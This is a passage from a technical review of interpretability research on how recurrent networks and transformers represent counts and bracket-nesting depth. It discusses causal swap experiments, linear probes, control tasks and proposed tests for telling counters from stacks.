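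Grant and colleagues analysed only networks that were at least 99% accurate, including on the four numbers left out of training. Those four numbers are a mild test of generalization, because a count of 9, for example, still occurs partway through every longer training string. Only the trigger's arrival at that count is new.

### One swap with numbers

A recurrent network's count may be spread over many units, so Grant and colleagues first looked for a better set of axes. The method is called distributed alignment search, and a single test has four steps:

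1. Run the network on two strings, a source and a target, and pause each run at a demonstration or response token.
2. Rotate both states by computing z = Qh, where h is the state and Q is an orthogonal matrix. This describes the state along new perpendicular axes without losing any information.
3. Copy the entries of z that should hold the count from the source into the target.
4. Rotate the target back, let it continue, and check whether it stops at the predicted step.

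The researchers froze the network and trained Q on 10,000 such swaps, then measured its accuracy on new ones. A swap counted as a success only if every later response token and the end marker matched the prediction.

Here is a made-up example with two units, where

```
Q = [  0.6   0.8 ]
    [ −0.8   0.6 ]
```

The first entry of z is the number of responses still owed, and the second is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it.

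| State | h | z = Qh |
|---|---|---|
| Source, after `DDDDD` | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Target, after `DDDDTRR` | (0.4, 2.2) | (2, 1) |
| Target after the swap | (2.2, 4.6) | (5, 1) |

Without the swap, the target run would produce two more responses and stop. With the swap, it should produce five more, for a total of seven responses to four demonstrations. No training string contains that combination, so the network can't have memorized it.

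Copying the first raw unit instead of the first entry of z would fail, because the target's h would become (3, 2.2), which rotates to (3.56, −1.08). The count would not be a whole number, and the phase would not be valid.

In a recurrent network, copying the entire state would always make the target run behave like the source, because the state is all the network keeps from earlier input. The test is informative because it copies only part of the state. In the example, the target run must still retain the information that the trigger has come.

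### Programs that predict different stopping points

Several programs solve the task, and they give different predictions for the same pair of runs:

| Program | What the swap copies | Further responses |
|---|---|---|
| One count that goes up and then down | The count | 5 |
| Two counts, compared with each other | The number of demonstrations | 3 |
| Two counts, compared with each other | The number of responses so far | 4 |
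| No stored count; adds up the input again at every step | The whole state | 2, as before |

Grant and colleagues trained a separate Q for each quantity. The next table gives the percentage of successful swaps. The "linear" rows use a wider class of maps than rotations.

| Network | Map | Quantity | Multi-object | Single-object | Same-object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Rotation | Single count | 94.6 | 90.8 | 37.0 |
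| GRU | Rotation | Demonstrations | 48.1 | 60.6 | 25.0 |
| GRU | Rotation | Responses | 41.7 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| GRU | Linear | Single count | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GRU | Linear | Demonstrations | 91.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| GRU | Linear | Responses | 92.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | Rotation | Single count | 99.3 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| LSTM | Rotation | Demonstrations | 54.2 | 40.9 | 86.0 |
| LSTM | Rotation | Responses | 53.7 | 43.9 | 80.1 |
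| LSTM | Linear | Single count | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| LSTM | Linear | Demonstrations | 98.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| LSTM | Linear | Responses | 98.6 | 99.1 | 97.0 |

With rotations, the single count clearly does best in the first two versions of the task. The two-count program's low scores matter as much as the single count's high ones, because a network with two counts could also pass the single-count test. Its state would contain the difference between the two counts, and changing that difference would move the stopping point in the same way. But a network that stored only the difference could not pass the tests for two separate counts.

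For the LSTMs, Grant and colleagues joined the hidden state h and the cell state c into one vector before rotating it. Their scores therefore don't show which of the two held the count.

#### Transformers

Swapping a single count in the transformers succeeded only 11% to 13% of the time. If strings and stopping points are drawn evenly, even a swap that did nothing would succeed in about 8% of pairs, because the two runs already have the same count. Copying the whole first-layer state from another response step left the output unchanged in 96.4% of cases.

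Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer needs a new attention layer for each step if it passes a running total from token to token. Their transformers had two layers, too few to do this for 20 steps. Instead, these networks seem to look back and add up the input again at each step, counting demonstrations as +1 and responses as −1. Changing the value of one input token had the predicted effect 80.0% of the time. This rose to 93.5% for networks trained on strings with blank tokens mixed in, which made it harder to rely on position.

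A probe may be able to read the count from two networks that behave identically, even if only one carries the count forward. Tiwari and colleagues decoded depth from one-layer transformers, which do not pass the final state at one symbol on to the next.

### Where the LSTM and GRU swaps failed

Grant and colleagues plotted two units in one multi-object LSTM that appeared to follow the count. Swapping both units moved the stopping point correctly only 39.9% of the time, the best result for any direct swap of raw units. A plot that matches the count is therefore poor evidence that the plotted units alone control the output. The same caution applies to the curves that Suzgun and colleagues matched to bracket depth by eye, although some of their networks were so small that few other units could have held the count.

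An earlier version of the paper reported that neither GRUs nor LSTMs trained on the same-object task matched any of the programs, and that three of the LSTMs were too inaccurate to analyse. In the published version, only the GRUs fail with rotations, at 37.0%. The LSTMs reach 95.8%, but the two-count program also does fairly well on them, so the evidence for a single count is weaker for the LSTMs.

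#### Maps that need not be rotations

A rotation fails if the count and phase directions are not perpendicular. Suppose each demonstration adds (1, 0) to the state and the trigger adds (3, 4). Copying the first entry from a run that has not reached the trigger into one that has also removes the 3 that belongs to the phase, so the target run stops three responses too early. Reading the count as the first entry minus 0.75 times the second cancels the phase, and the count can then be changed through the first entry alone.

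A rotation cannot do this because it reads and writes along the same directions. Grant and colleagues therefore allowed any invertible linear map, which raised the single-count score for same-object GRUs from 37.0% to 99.1%. The state already contained the count, mixed with the phase.

However, the wider class also raised the two-count program to at least 91.7% everywhere, so it hardly distinguishes between the programs any more. The two-count program can score highly even if a network uses only one count. If the network also has a trace of the number of demonstrations, too weak to affect its output, a linear map can amplify that trace and write it into the count that the network does use. The swap then succeeds as if the network stored two counts and compared them.

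A trace of string length, combined with the count, would be enough to recover the number of demonstrations. After the trigger, the length excluding markers is demonstrations plus responses, and the count is demonstrations minus responses, so half their sum gives this number. This is a realistic possibility because LSTMs sometimes track length without needing to, but Grant and colleagues did not test for it.

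To show that linear maps can't match every program, they tested a program that divides a fixed distance into as many equal steps as there were demonstrations. Even with a linear map, it scored clearly lower than the single count. When they used a linear map to swap just one dimension, the single count reached 94.4% in multi-object GRUs and 92.4% in multi-object LSTMs, so most of its effect lies along a single direction. In the same-object task, it reached 68.0% in GRUs and 86.4% in LSTMs.

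Allowing unrestricted maps would make the test worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such maps can match any network to any program. In one of their experiments, the maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. Linear maps are more limited, but the scores for two counts suggest that even linear maps are quite permissive.

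Swaps can also produce states that no real string would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common with several methods, including this one. This is harmless if the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later computation. But it can activate a pathway that is normally idle, and if that pathway gives the predicted answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. One remedy the paper proposes is to train the map to keep swapped states close to natural ones.

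### A graded count with a limit of 20

Grant and colleagues call the count in these networks "graded", meaning that the success of a swap depended on the numbers involved. A variable in an ordinary computer program, by contrast, can hold 17 as easily as 3. In multi-object GRUs, swaps worked less well for larger counts and for counts that were further apart. This effect was stronger in small networks than in large ones.

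They suggest the training data may be the cause. Every training string passes through a count of 1, but only strings with 20 demonstrations reach 20. The swaps used to train Q were skewed towards small numbers in the same way, so some of the unevenness may come from the measurement rather than the network.

The GRU's update rule might contribute too. Its steps shrink as the count rises, so a swap error of the same size matters more at high counts.

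The GRU results are consistent with the argument by Weiss and colleagues that GRUs cannot count without limit. A state confined to values between −1 and 1 can represent the numbers from 0 to 20, since even a single unit could keep them 0.1 apart. Grant and colleagues accept that their program may not describe the networks beyond 20 and say that one could simply add a limit to its count. With that limit, the program would be a bounded shortcut. The swaps show that a GRU uses a count within the training range, but they don't show what happens at 21.

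During training, the success of the swaps rose with task accuracy and levelled off at about the same time. If the networks had first memorized an answer for each number and only later merged these answers into a count, the success of the swaps should have lagged behind accuracy.

### What is missing for brackets

In this task, the count rises until a marker appears and then falls, so the network doesn't have to track nesting. In Dyck-1, the count can switch between rising and falling after any symbol, and in Dyck-2 the network must also remember the types of the open brackets in order. Grant and colleagues have shown that recurrent networks use a count, but not that they use a stack.

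No published study appears to have swapped a depth or a stored bracket between two runs of an LSTM trained on Dyck-1 or Dyck-2. The closest test on an LSTM is probably the one that removed single units from the network trained on nested agreement.

A swap for Dyck-2 would be easy to design. After `([`, one could replace the part of the state that should hold the oldest bracket with the same part from a run on `[[`. The top of the stack is unchanged, so the network should still predict `]` next, but after that it should predict `]` again instead of `)`. If the network used the slots that Hewitt and colleagues describe, the swap would have to change the cell state c, since the hidden state h shows only the top bracket.

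Such a test could fail even on a network that stores the list. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) used interventions on GRUs that had to memorize a sequence and repeat it. GRUs with 128 or more units stored the tokens in separate linear subspaces, one for each position. GRUs with 48 or 64 units instead distinguished the positions by the size of the values, so no single direction held one position's token. A linear swap would not cleanly replace one item in these smaller networks, and the same problem would arise with a stack stored in the digits of one number.

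### Removing depth from transformers

The interventions closest to the bracket experiments are on transformers. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, followed up the probes of Tiwari and colleagues by removing what such a probe reads. He trained one-layer transformers to predict the legal next symbols in Shuffle-k strings of up to 50 symbols, then trained a linear probe for the depth of each bracket type. From the probe's weights he took the direction w along which its scores varied most, scaled to length 1, and subtracted that direction from the state:

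```
h′ = h − (w · h) w
```

The share of strings with every prediction correct fell from 100% to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the network needs its representation of the stack. (In a Shuffle-k language each "stack" holds only one type of bracket, so it amounts to a counter.)

The fall seems larger than it is because a single error makes the whole string count as wrong. Singh points out that accuracy per symbol fell much less.

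Singh also edited only the final states, just before the output layer, and did not rerun the transformer. For each symbol, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the state, v · h. Replacing h with the edited state h′ has the same effect as removing the probe's direction w from v. The experiment therefore shows that the output layer reads from that direction, but it can't show that the transformer uses depth in any earlier computation. Singh takes the collapse as a sign that no other encoding could compensate, but no transformer layers ran after the edit, so none had a chance to. He names editing states in the middle of the network as the next step.

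The result also does not show that the output depends on the depth itself. A closing bracket is legal in Shuffle-k whenever the depth for its type is above zero. If the removed direction mainly separated zero from nonzero depths, accuracy would collapse in the same way, even if the network never distinguished a depth of 2 from a depth of 3. Replacing a depth of 2 with a depth of 3 could test this. If the output depends on the depth itself, the network should predict that closing brackets become illegal later. The comparison with random directions is also a weak test. In a state with 64 entries, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/64 of the squared length, so removing it changes very little.

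In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found the opposite for depth. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets with 20 to 40 types and depth limits of 10 to 18. A probe could partly recover the depth from the second layer, with a correlation of 0.67 in the base model, but removing the information the probe used had almost no effect on which closing brackets the model chose. Blocking the attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

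The two tasks explain most of this difference. In Shuffle-k, the legal next symbols depend on whether each depth is zero, while in a Dyck language the type of a closing bracket depends on the opening bracket it matches, not on how many brackets are open. Predicting that type therefore did not require the depth, although a probe could recover the depth from the network.

The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions their probes had identified from the vectors that steer attention, attention to the matching bracket fell sharply. This information may therefore have helped the network locate the right bracket earlier, even though removing it from the second layer's state had no effect.

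## What a decoded depth can and cannot show

Sharma and colleagues could partly recover depth from transformers that did not need it to choose closing brackets. Recurrent networks raise a different problem, because some probe will always recover depth from a network that predicts next characters without mistakes, whatever procedure the network uses. The important questions are how simple the probe is and which strings it still works on, and the main experiments differ widely on both. The last two rows of the table cover transformers, and the others cover recurrent networks.

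| Study | Language and task | State and method | What it recovered | Longer or deeper strings | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strobelt and colleagues | Brackets with digits that give the depth, next symbol | c, threshold search | Cells active at level four | Not tested | None |
| Weiss and colleagues | a^n b^n, accept or reject | c, plots | Cells that count | Correct to n = 256 after training to 100 | None |
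| Suzgun and colleagues | Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k, next character | c, plots | One cell for each depth | Median of 98% or more at twice the length | None |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Dyck-2, next character | c and h, plots | No clear pattern | Median of 0.2% at twice the length | None |
| Sennhauser and Berwick | Dyck-2, bracket closing | c and h together, linear layer for depth | Depth to within 1.34 levels at best | Over five times the errors on omitted distances and depths | None |
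| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Dyck-2, next character | c, probe with one hidden layer | Depth without errors | 75.1% at twice the length, or 99.6% with a depth limit of ten | None |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Dyck-2 to depth ten, next character | h, linear layers trained with the LSTM | The stack | Stack still readable at three times the length | None |
| Lakretz and colleagues | Nested agreement, next word | Single units and h, plots | One unit that carries three nouns | Longer gaps but not deeper nesting | Disabled single units |
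| Takashiro and colleagues | Dyck-(30,5), bracket closing | Hidden states, linear layers | Mostly the top bracket | LSTMs fail soon after the training length | None |
| Grant and colleagues | Counting out responses | c and h together, learned rotation | A single count | Tested only up to the training limit of 20 | Swapped counts between runs |
| Jiang | Dyck-2, reporting the depth | Output of each layer, linear classifier | Depth, almost without errors | 61.6% at three times the length | Removed directions |
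| Tiwari and colleagues | Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k, next character | Last layer, linear and deeper classifiers | Depth of each type | Not tested | None |
| Singh | Shuffle-k, next character | Last layer, linear classifier | Depth of each type | Not tested | Removed one direction |

### Why some probe has to succeed

If two prefixes leave different sequences of brackets open, and those brackets are closed one at a time, newest first, some closing bracket will eventually be legal in one case but not the other. This happens when the newest brackets still open differ in type, or when only one case has brackets left to close. For example, `]` is legal after `([` but not after `[(`. With `(` and `((`, one `)` is legal in both cases, but a second is legal only after `((`.

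A recurrent network carries only its state forward. If two prefixes require different answers but put the network in the same state, it will give the same answer after both, and at least one will be wrong. A network that is right in both cases must therefore reach a different state after each prefix. Hewitt and colleagues use this reasoning for their lower bound on memory.

Each state of an error-free network corresponds to exactly one list of open brackets. A table pairing each state the network reaches with its list would therefore decode the depth and the whole stack perfectly, whether the network has a tidy stack or an unrelated state for every list. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out more generally, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, that an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

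For an LSTM, the argument applies to the cell state c and the hidden state h taken together, but not to either one alone. The hidden state only has to contain what the output layer needs for the next prediction, and in the slot construction it contains only the top bracket.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the task required the information, because networks can store more than they need. Jiang trained transformers on four bracket types but had them report only which of two groups the top bracket belonged to. A probe could still identify the exact type up to 59% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

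### What a probe adds

A probe's simplicity is informative because a linear probe can't look up arbitrary states one by one. But it can read a counter held in a single cell, even when it treats each depth as a separate class. If the cell's value is x and the class for depth j gets the score jx − j²/2, the highest score always goes to the whole number nearest x. For example, when x = 2.9, depths 2, 3 and 4 score 3.8, 4.2 and 3.6.

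Such a classifier cannot output a depth that was missing from its training data. A regression outputs a number, so it can be fitted on depths up to ten and tested on depth 15. It should decode depth 15 correctly if the network keeps an exact counter, but there is no reason to expect this if the network gives each depth an unrelated state. None of the studies in the table reports this test. The closest is Bhattamishra and colleagues' test on longer strings, which kept the same depth limit.

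A failed probe on new strings is unsurprising if the network itself fails on them. It is more interesting when the network fails but still keeps a count. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM gave the wrong answer on a^1000 b^1000 while some of its cells were still visibly counting, so the count had become inaccurate but had not disappeared.

A linear probe does not show where the depth is stored. Jiang removed the direction his probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. In almost every network, the new probe was as accurate as the old one, because depth could also be read from other directions. In LSTMs trained to report depth, he removed 100 of the 128 directions, one after another, and a new probe was still right 42% of the time, compared with about 24% for guessing from the position in the string.

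Removing the first 32 of these directions reduced the LSTMs' above-chance accuracy by 57%, but removing 32 random directions also reduced it by 28%. Jiang therefore makes a weaker claim for the LSTMs and GRUs than for the transformers and state-space models. All of these networks had to output the depth, so some dependence on it was inevitable. Singh removed only one direction, so the depth may well have remained readable from others.

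### How little of the stack depth reveals

With two bracket types and a depth limit of ten, there are 11 possible depths and 2,047 possible stacks. Keeping one count for each type falls in between:

| What the network stores | Possible values | Bits | Prefixes it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 11 | 3.5 | `((` and `([` |
| One count for each type | 66 | 6.0 | `([` and `[(` |
| Types of all open brackets, in order | 2,047 | 11.0 | None with different open brackets |

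With two bracket types and a depth limit of ten, there are 2,047 possible stacks, and identifying one takes about 11 bits if all are equally common. Knowing the depth would then supply only about 2 of those bits, less than the maximum of 3.5, because half of the stacks have depth ten and a quarter have depth nine. At depth ten, 1,024 different stacks remain possible. With 128 types and a depth limit of five, the whole stack takes about 35 bits and the depth at most 2.6.

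A depth probe can be perfect on a Dyck-2 network that has no information about which bracket to close. Decoding the type of the top bracket is better evidence that the network has this information, but a probe can score well on that task from counts alone too. Jiang looked at closing brackets that expose a bracket opened at least eight symbols earlier, and tested whether probes could identify the exposed bracket's type. A probe given only the count of each symbol so far was right 75.5% of the time.

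To rule out the possibility that a probe was relying on counts and the last four symbols, Jiang built a test set in which these were no help, so a probe given only these scored exactly 50%. On this set, a probe of the third layer scored 96.1% for transformers trained on the contents of the stack and 54.3% for transformers trained on depth. The earlier LSTM studies had no such control. Sennhauser and Berwick's error of under 1.8% on open brackets is much lower than the 24.5% error from counts alone in Jiang's test, though the two studies tested different positions.

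### Poor decoding in 2018 and perfect decoding in 2020

Sennhauser and Berwick decoded depth with an average error of 1.34 levels, and two years later Bhattamishra and colleagues decoded it without error. No published experiment explains the difference, so what follows is inference.

If depth cannot be decoded from a network that closes brackets perfectly, the most likely cause is the task, which can be solved without storing depth. Suppose the network has room for fifty brackets and fills every unused place with `{`. Its memory is then the same before the string starts, after `{` and after `{{`. It still predicts every closing bracket correctly, because the experimenter only stops the string where some bracket is open. The argument that depth must be decodable fails here, because `{` and `{{` never require different answers.

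A probe of this imaginary network could find the oldest `[` but could not tell how many `{` lay beneath it. If both types and all depths are about equally common, there is on average one such `{`, and even the best guess is off by about one level. A network can therefore close every bracket correctly even when a probe's depth estimate is this far off. Sennhauser and Berwick found a somewhat larger error, 1.34 levels, in their largest network, but the similarity may be a coincidence and doesn't show that their LSTM worked this way.

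The next-character task does require different states for `{` and `{{`, so a good enough probe must find the depth.

The type of probe may also matter, since only the 2020 probe had a hidden layer. But a linear probe can be enough. Jiang's linear probe decoded depth almost perfectly from the second layer of his LSTMs onwards, although those LSTMs were trained to predict depth. From the first layer, its score was only 73% of the way from chance to perfect.

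The difference in scoring explains little of the gap between the 2018 and 2020 results. The 2018 figure is the average distance between the decoded and true depths, while the 2020 figure is the share of strings with every depth decoded correctly, which is the harder test. Rounding could hide errors of up to half a level, but not an average error of 1.34 levels. The difference in strings probably contributed more, since the 2018 strings had 100 symbols and could nest up to 50 levels deep.

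To distinguish between the two main explanations, one could train a separate LSTM on each task, using the same strings, and fit both kinds of probe to each network. If the task is responsible, even the probe with a hidden layer should do poorly on the bracket-closing network.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe has its own weights, so it may succeed by learning the answers rather than by reading them from the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. In their example, the real task was to label English words by part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

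They tested probes on ELMo, a set of word representations taken from a large LSTM language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform similarly on the real task, but the large one could have memorized most of its answers. The usual way to limit memorization in such a probe is to randomly switch off some of its units during training, but this did not help.

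Hewitt and Liang also used an untrained baseline, an LSTM with random weights run over ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo.

An untrained LSTM would be a useful baseline for brackets too. If its weights start near zero, its forget gates start near 0.5, so the trace of each symbol halves at every step. A flexible probe could work out the depth of short strings from the remaining traces of the last few symbols. None of the depth-probing studies in the table reports such a baseline. Dave and colleagues came closest with frozen random LSTMs, but they tested acceptance of whole strings, not depth. Jiang also probed two language models with 1.4 billion parameters that were not trained on his task. The probes gave the correct depth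 73% and 76% of the time, against 9% by chance, perhaps because ordinary training text contains plenty of brackets.

Selectivity has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random word labels, which would make it unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since a representation that identifies the word also determines its random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the representations, which also reflects how hard the labels are to extract. Selectivity remains in common use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

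### Depth probes in transformers

Tiwari and colleagues brought control tasks to bracket languages when they probed transformers for depth. They trained the probes, which ranged from linear ones to networks with six layers, on 8,000 strings and validated them on 2,000. Singh lists some of the resulting selectivities for linear probes:

| Language | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 68.7% |
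| Shuffle-4 | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 85.8% |

These figures are harder to interpret than Hewitt and Liang's because the control is different. Dyck-1 has only two symbols, so a random label for each symbol would be trivial to memorize. Tiwari and colleagues randomized the depths instead. But if these labels follow no rule, memorizing them cannot help a probe on new strings, and even a very flexible probe will do badly. A low control score is therefore weak evidence about the probe's capacity to memorize.

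The control may also have been too easy to beat. The selectivity of 85.8% on Shuffle-6 means the control probe was right at most 14.2% of the time. In a balanced string of up to 50 symbols, the average depth is at most 12.5, or about 2.1 per type if all six types are equally common. If no depth accounted for more than 14.2% of positions, the average per type would be at least 3, so the most common depth must account for more than that share. A probe that always guessed the most common depth would therefore have been more accurate than the control, and the selectivity is larger than the improvement over that guess.

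As a control, Jiang moved whole sequences of depths from one string to another, which kept each depth as common as before at each position. The control probes scored 24%, the same as guessing depth from position, while the real probes reached 100%.

A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would assign each possible stack in Dyck-2 a random number from 0 to 10 and keep it the same in every string. A probe that works as a lookup table over states would learn these numbers as well as it learns the depth. A simple probe should learn the depth much more easily than the random numbers, if the network stores depth in a simple form.

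Tiwari and colleagues' check on a compiled Dyck-1 transformer shows that their method can detect depth where it is present. It would also help to test the probes on a compiled network that does not compute depth, to see whether they still detect it.

The guarantee for recurrent networks does not extend to these transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols instead of carrying everything forward. Depth is still easy for them to compute. If attention averages over the string so far, with each opening bracket counted as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, the result is the depth divided by the number of symbols. For Dyck-1, the network only has to compute whether this is above zero. A probe for the exact depth must also correct for position, which may be one reason Dyck-1 gave the lowest selectivity.

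The probes used strings of up to 50 symbols from the transformers' training data, so the high scores are not evidence about longer or deeper strings.

### Whether to call it a stack

Tiwari et al. and Singh both call what they found stack representations. There is a formal case for the term, since Suzgun et al. define a machine with one counter as a stack machine whose stack can hold only one kind of symbol. A stack of three round brackets contains the same information as the number 3, and a Shuffle-k language can be described with either k stacks or k counters.

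The word "stack" suggests more than the experiments tested. A stack differs from a counter in keeping its items in order, and order makes no difference when all the items are the same. In Shuffle-2, a network may treat `([` and `[(` as identical, since the same continuations are legal after both. "Counter" would be the better word, and Tiwari and colleagues themselves write of counter variables in the network's representations. The distinction matters most when someone cites the work as evidence about hierarchy, because evidence that a network tracks six separate depths does not show which bracket it would close first.

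### Telling four procedures apart

A network that predicts depth correctly on its training strings might be using any of four procedures:

- An exact counter adds and subtracts equal steps and works at any depth, as far as the arithmetic allows.
- A counter of limited range does the same approximately, until its errors or the squashing of its values spoil the count.
- A memorized table has a separate state for each depth or stack that occurred in training, with no common pattern between them.
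- A stack of limited depth stores the types of the open brackets in order and runs out of room at some point.

Each pair calls for a different test:

| Procedures | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counter or limited counter | Thousands of symbols, with both shallow and deep blocks | The exact counter returns to the same value at every zero; the limited one drifts or flattens out |
| Exact counter or table | Depths beyond those in training | The counter stays correct; the table has no state for the first new depth |
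| Limited counter or table | Within the training range, take the change that `(` makes at depth two and add it to a state at depth six | With a counter, the network behaves as if at depth seven; with a table, the change has no reason to work there |
| Exact counter or limited stack | Same counts in a different order, then very deep strings of one type | The counter ignores order but keeps counting; the stack respects order but runs out of room |
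| Limited counter or limited stack | Same counts in a different order | The counter gives the same answers for both orders; the stack gives different ones |
| Table or limited stack | Combinations of open brackets that training left out | The stack closes them correctly; the table has no state for them |

The tests of order need two bracket types, so no experiment on Dyck-1 can distinguish a counter from a stack. They also need prefixes with the same counts and the same newest bracket, because a network with two counters that separately stores the newest bracket would get `([` and `[(` right. It would fail on `([(` and `[((`, which match in both respects. After the next `)`, the next closing bracket must be `]` for the first prefix and `)` for the second.

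In a test of new combinations, every bracket type should still appear at every level during training, so that only the combinations are new. The LSTMs that Hewitt and colleagues trained on 128 types passed a test of this kind, which is strong evidence against a memorized table. With two types and a depth limit of ten, experimenters would have to withhold some stacks from training deliberately, because ordinary training strings can cover most of the 2,047 possible stacks.

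Real networks may combine these procedures. An LSTM could count depth accurately enough for its training strings, store the newest few brackets in order, and store the older ones only imprecisely. It would then pass the test of order near the top of the stack and fail it further down, so researchers should report the result for each level separately.

An exact counter is the hardest of the four to confirm, because a network that has been right for 100,000 symbols may still fail later. Confirming it requires examining the weights, as Lan, Geyer and colleagues did when they proved that some of their small evolved networks were correct for inputs of any length.
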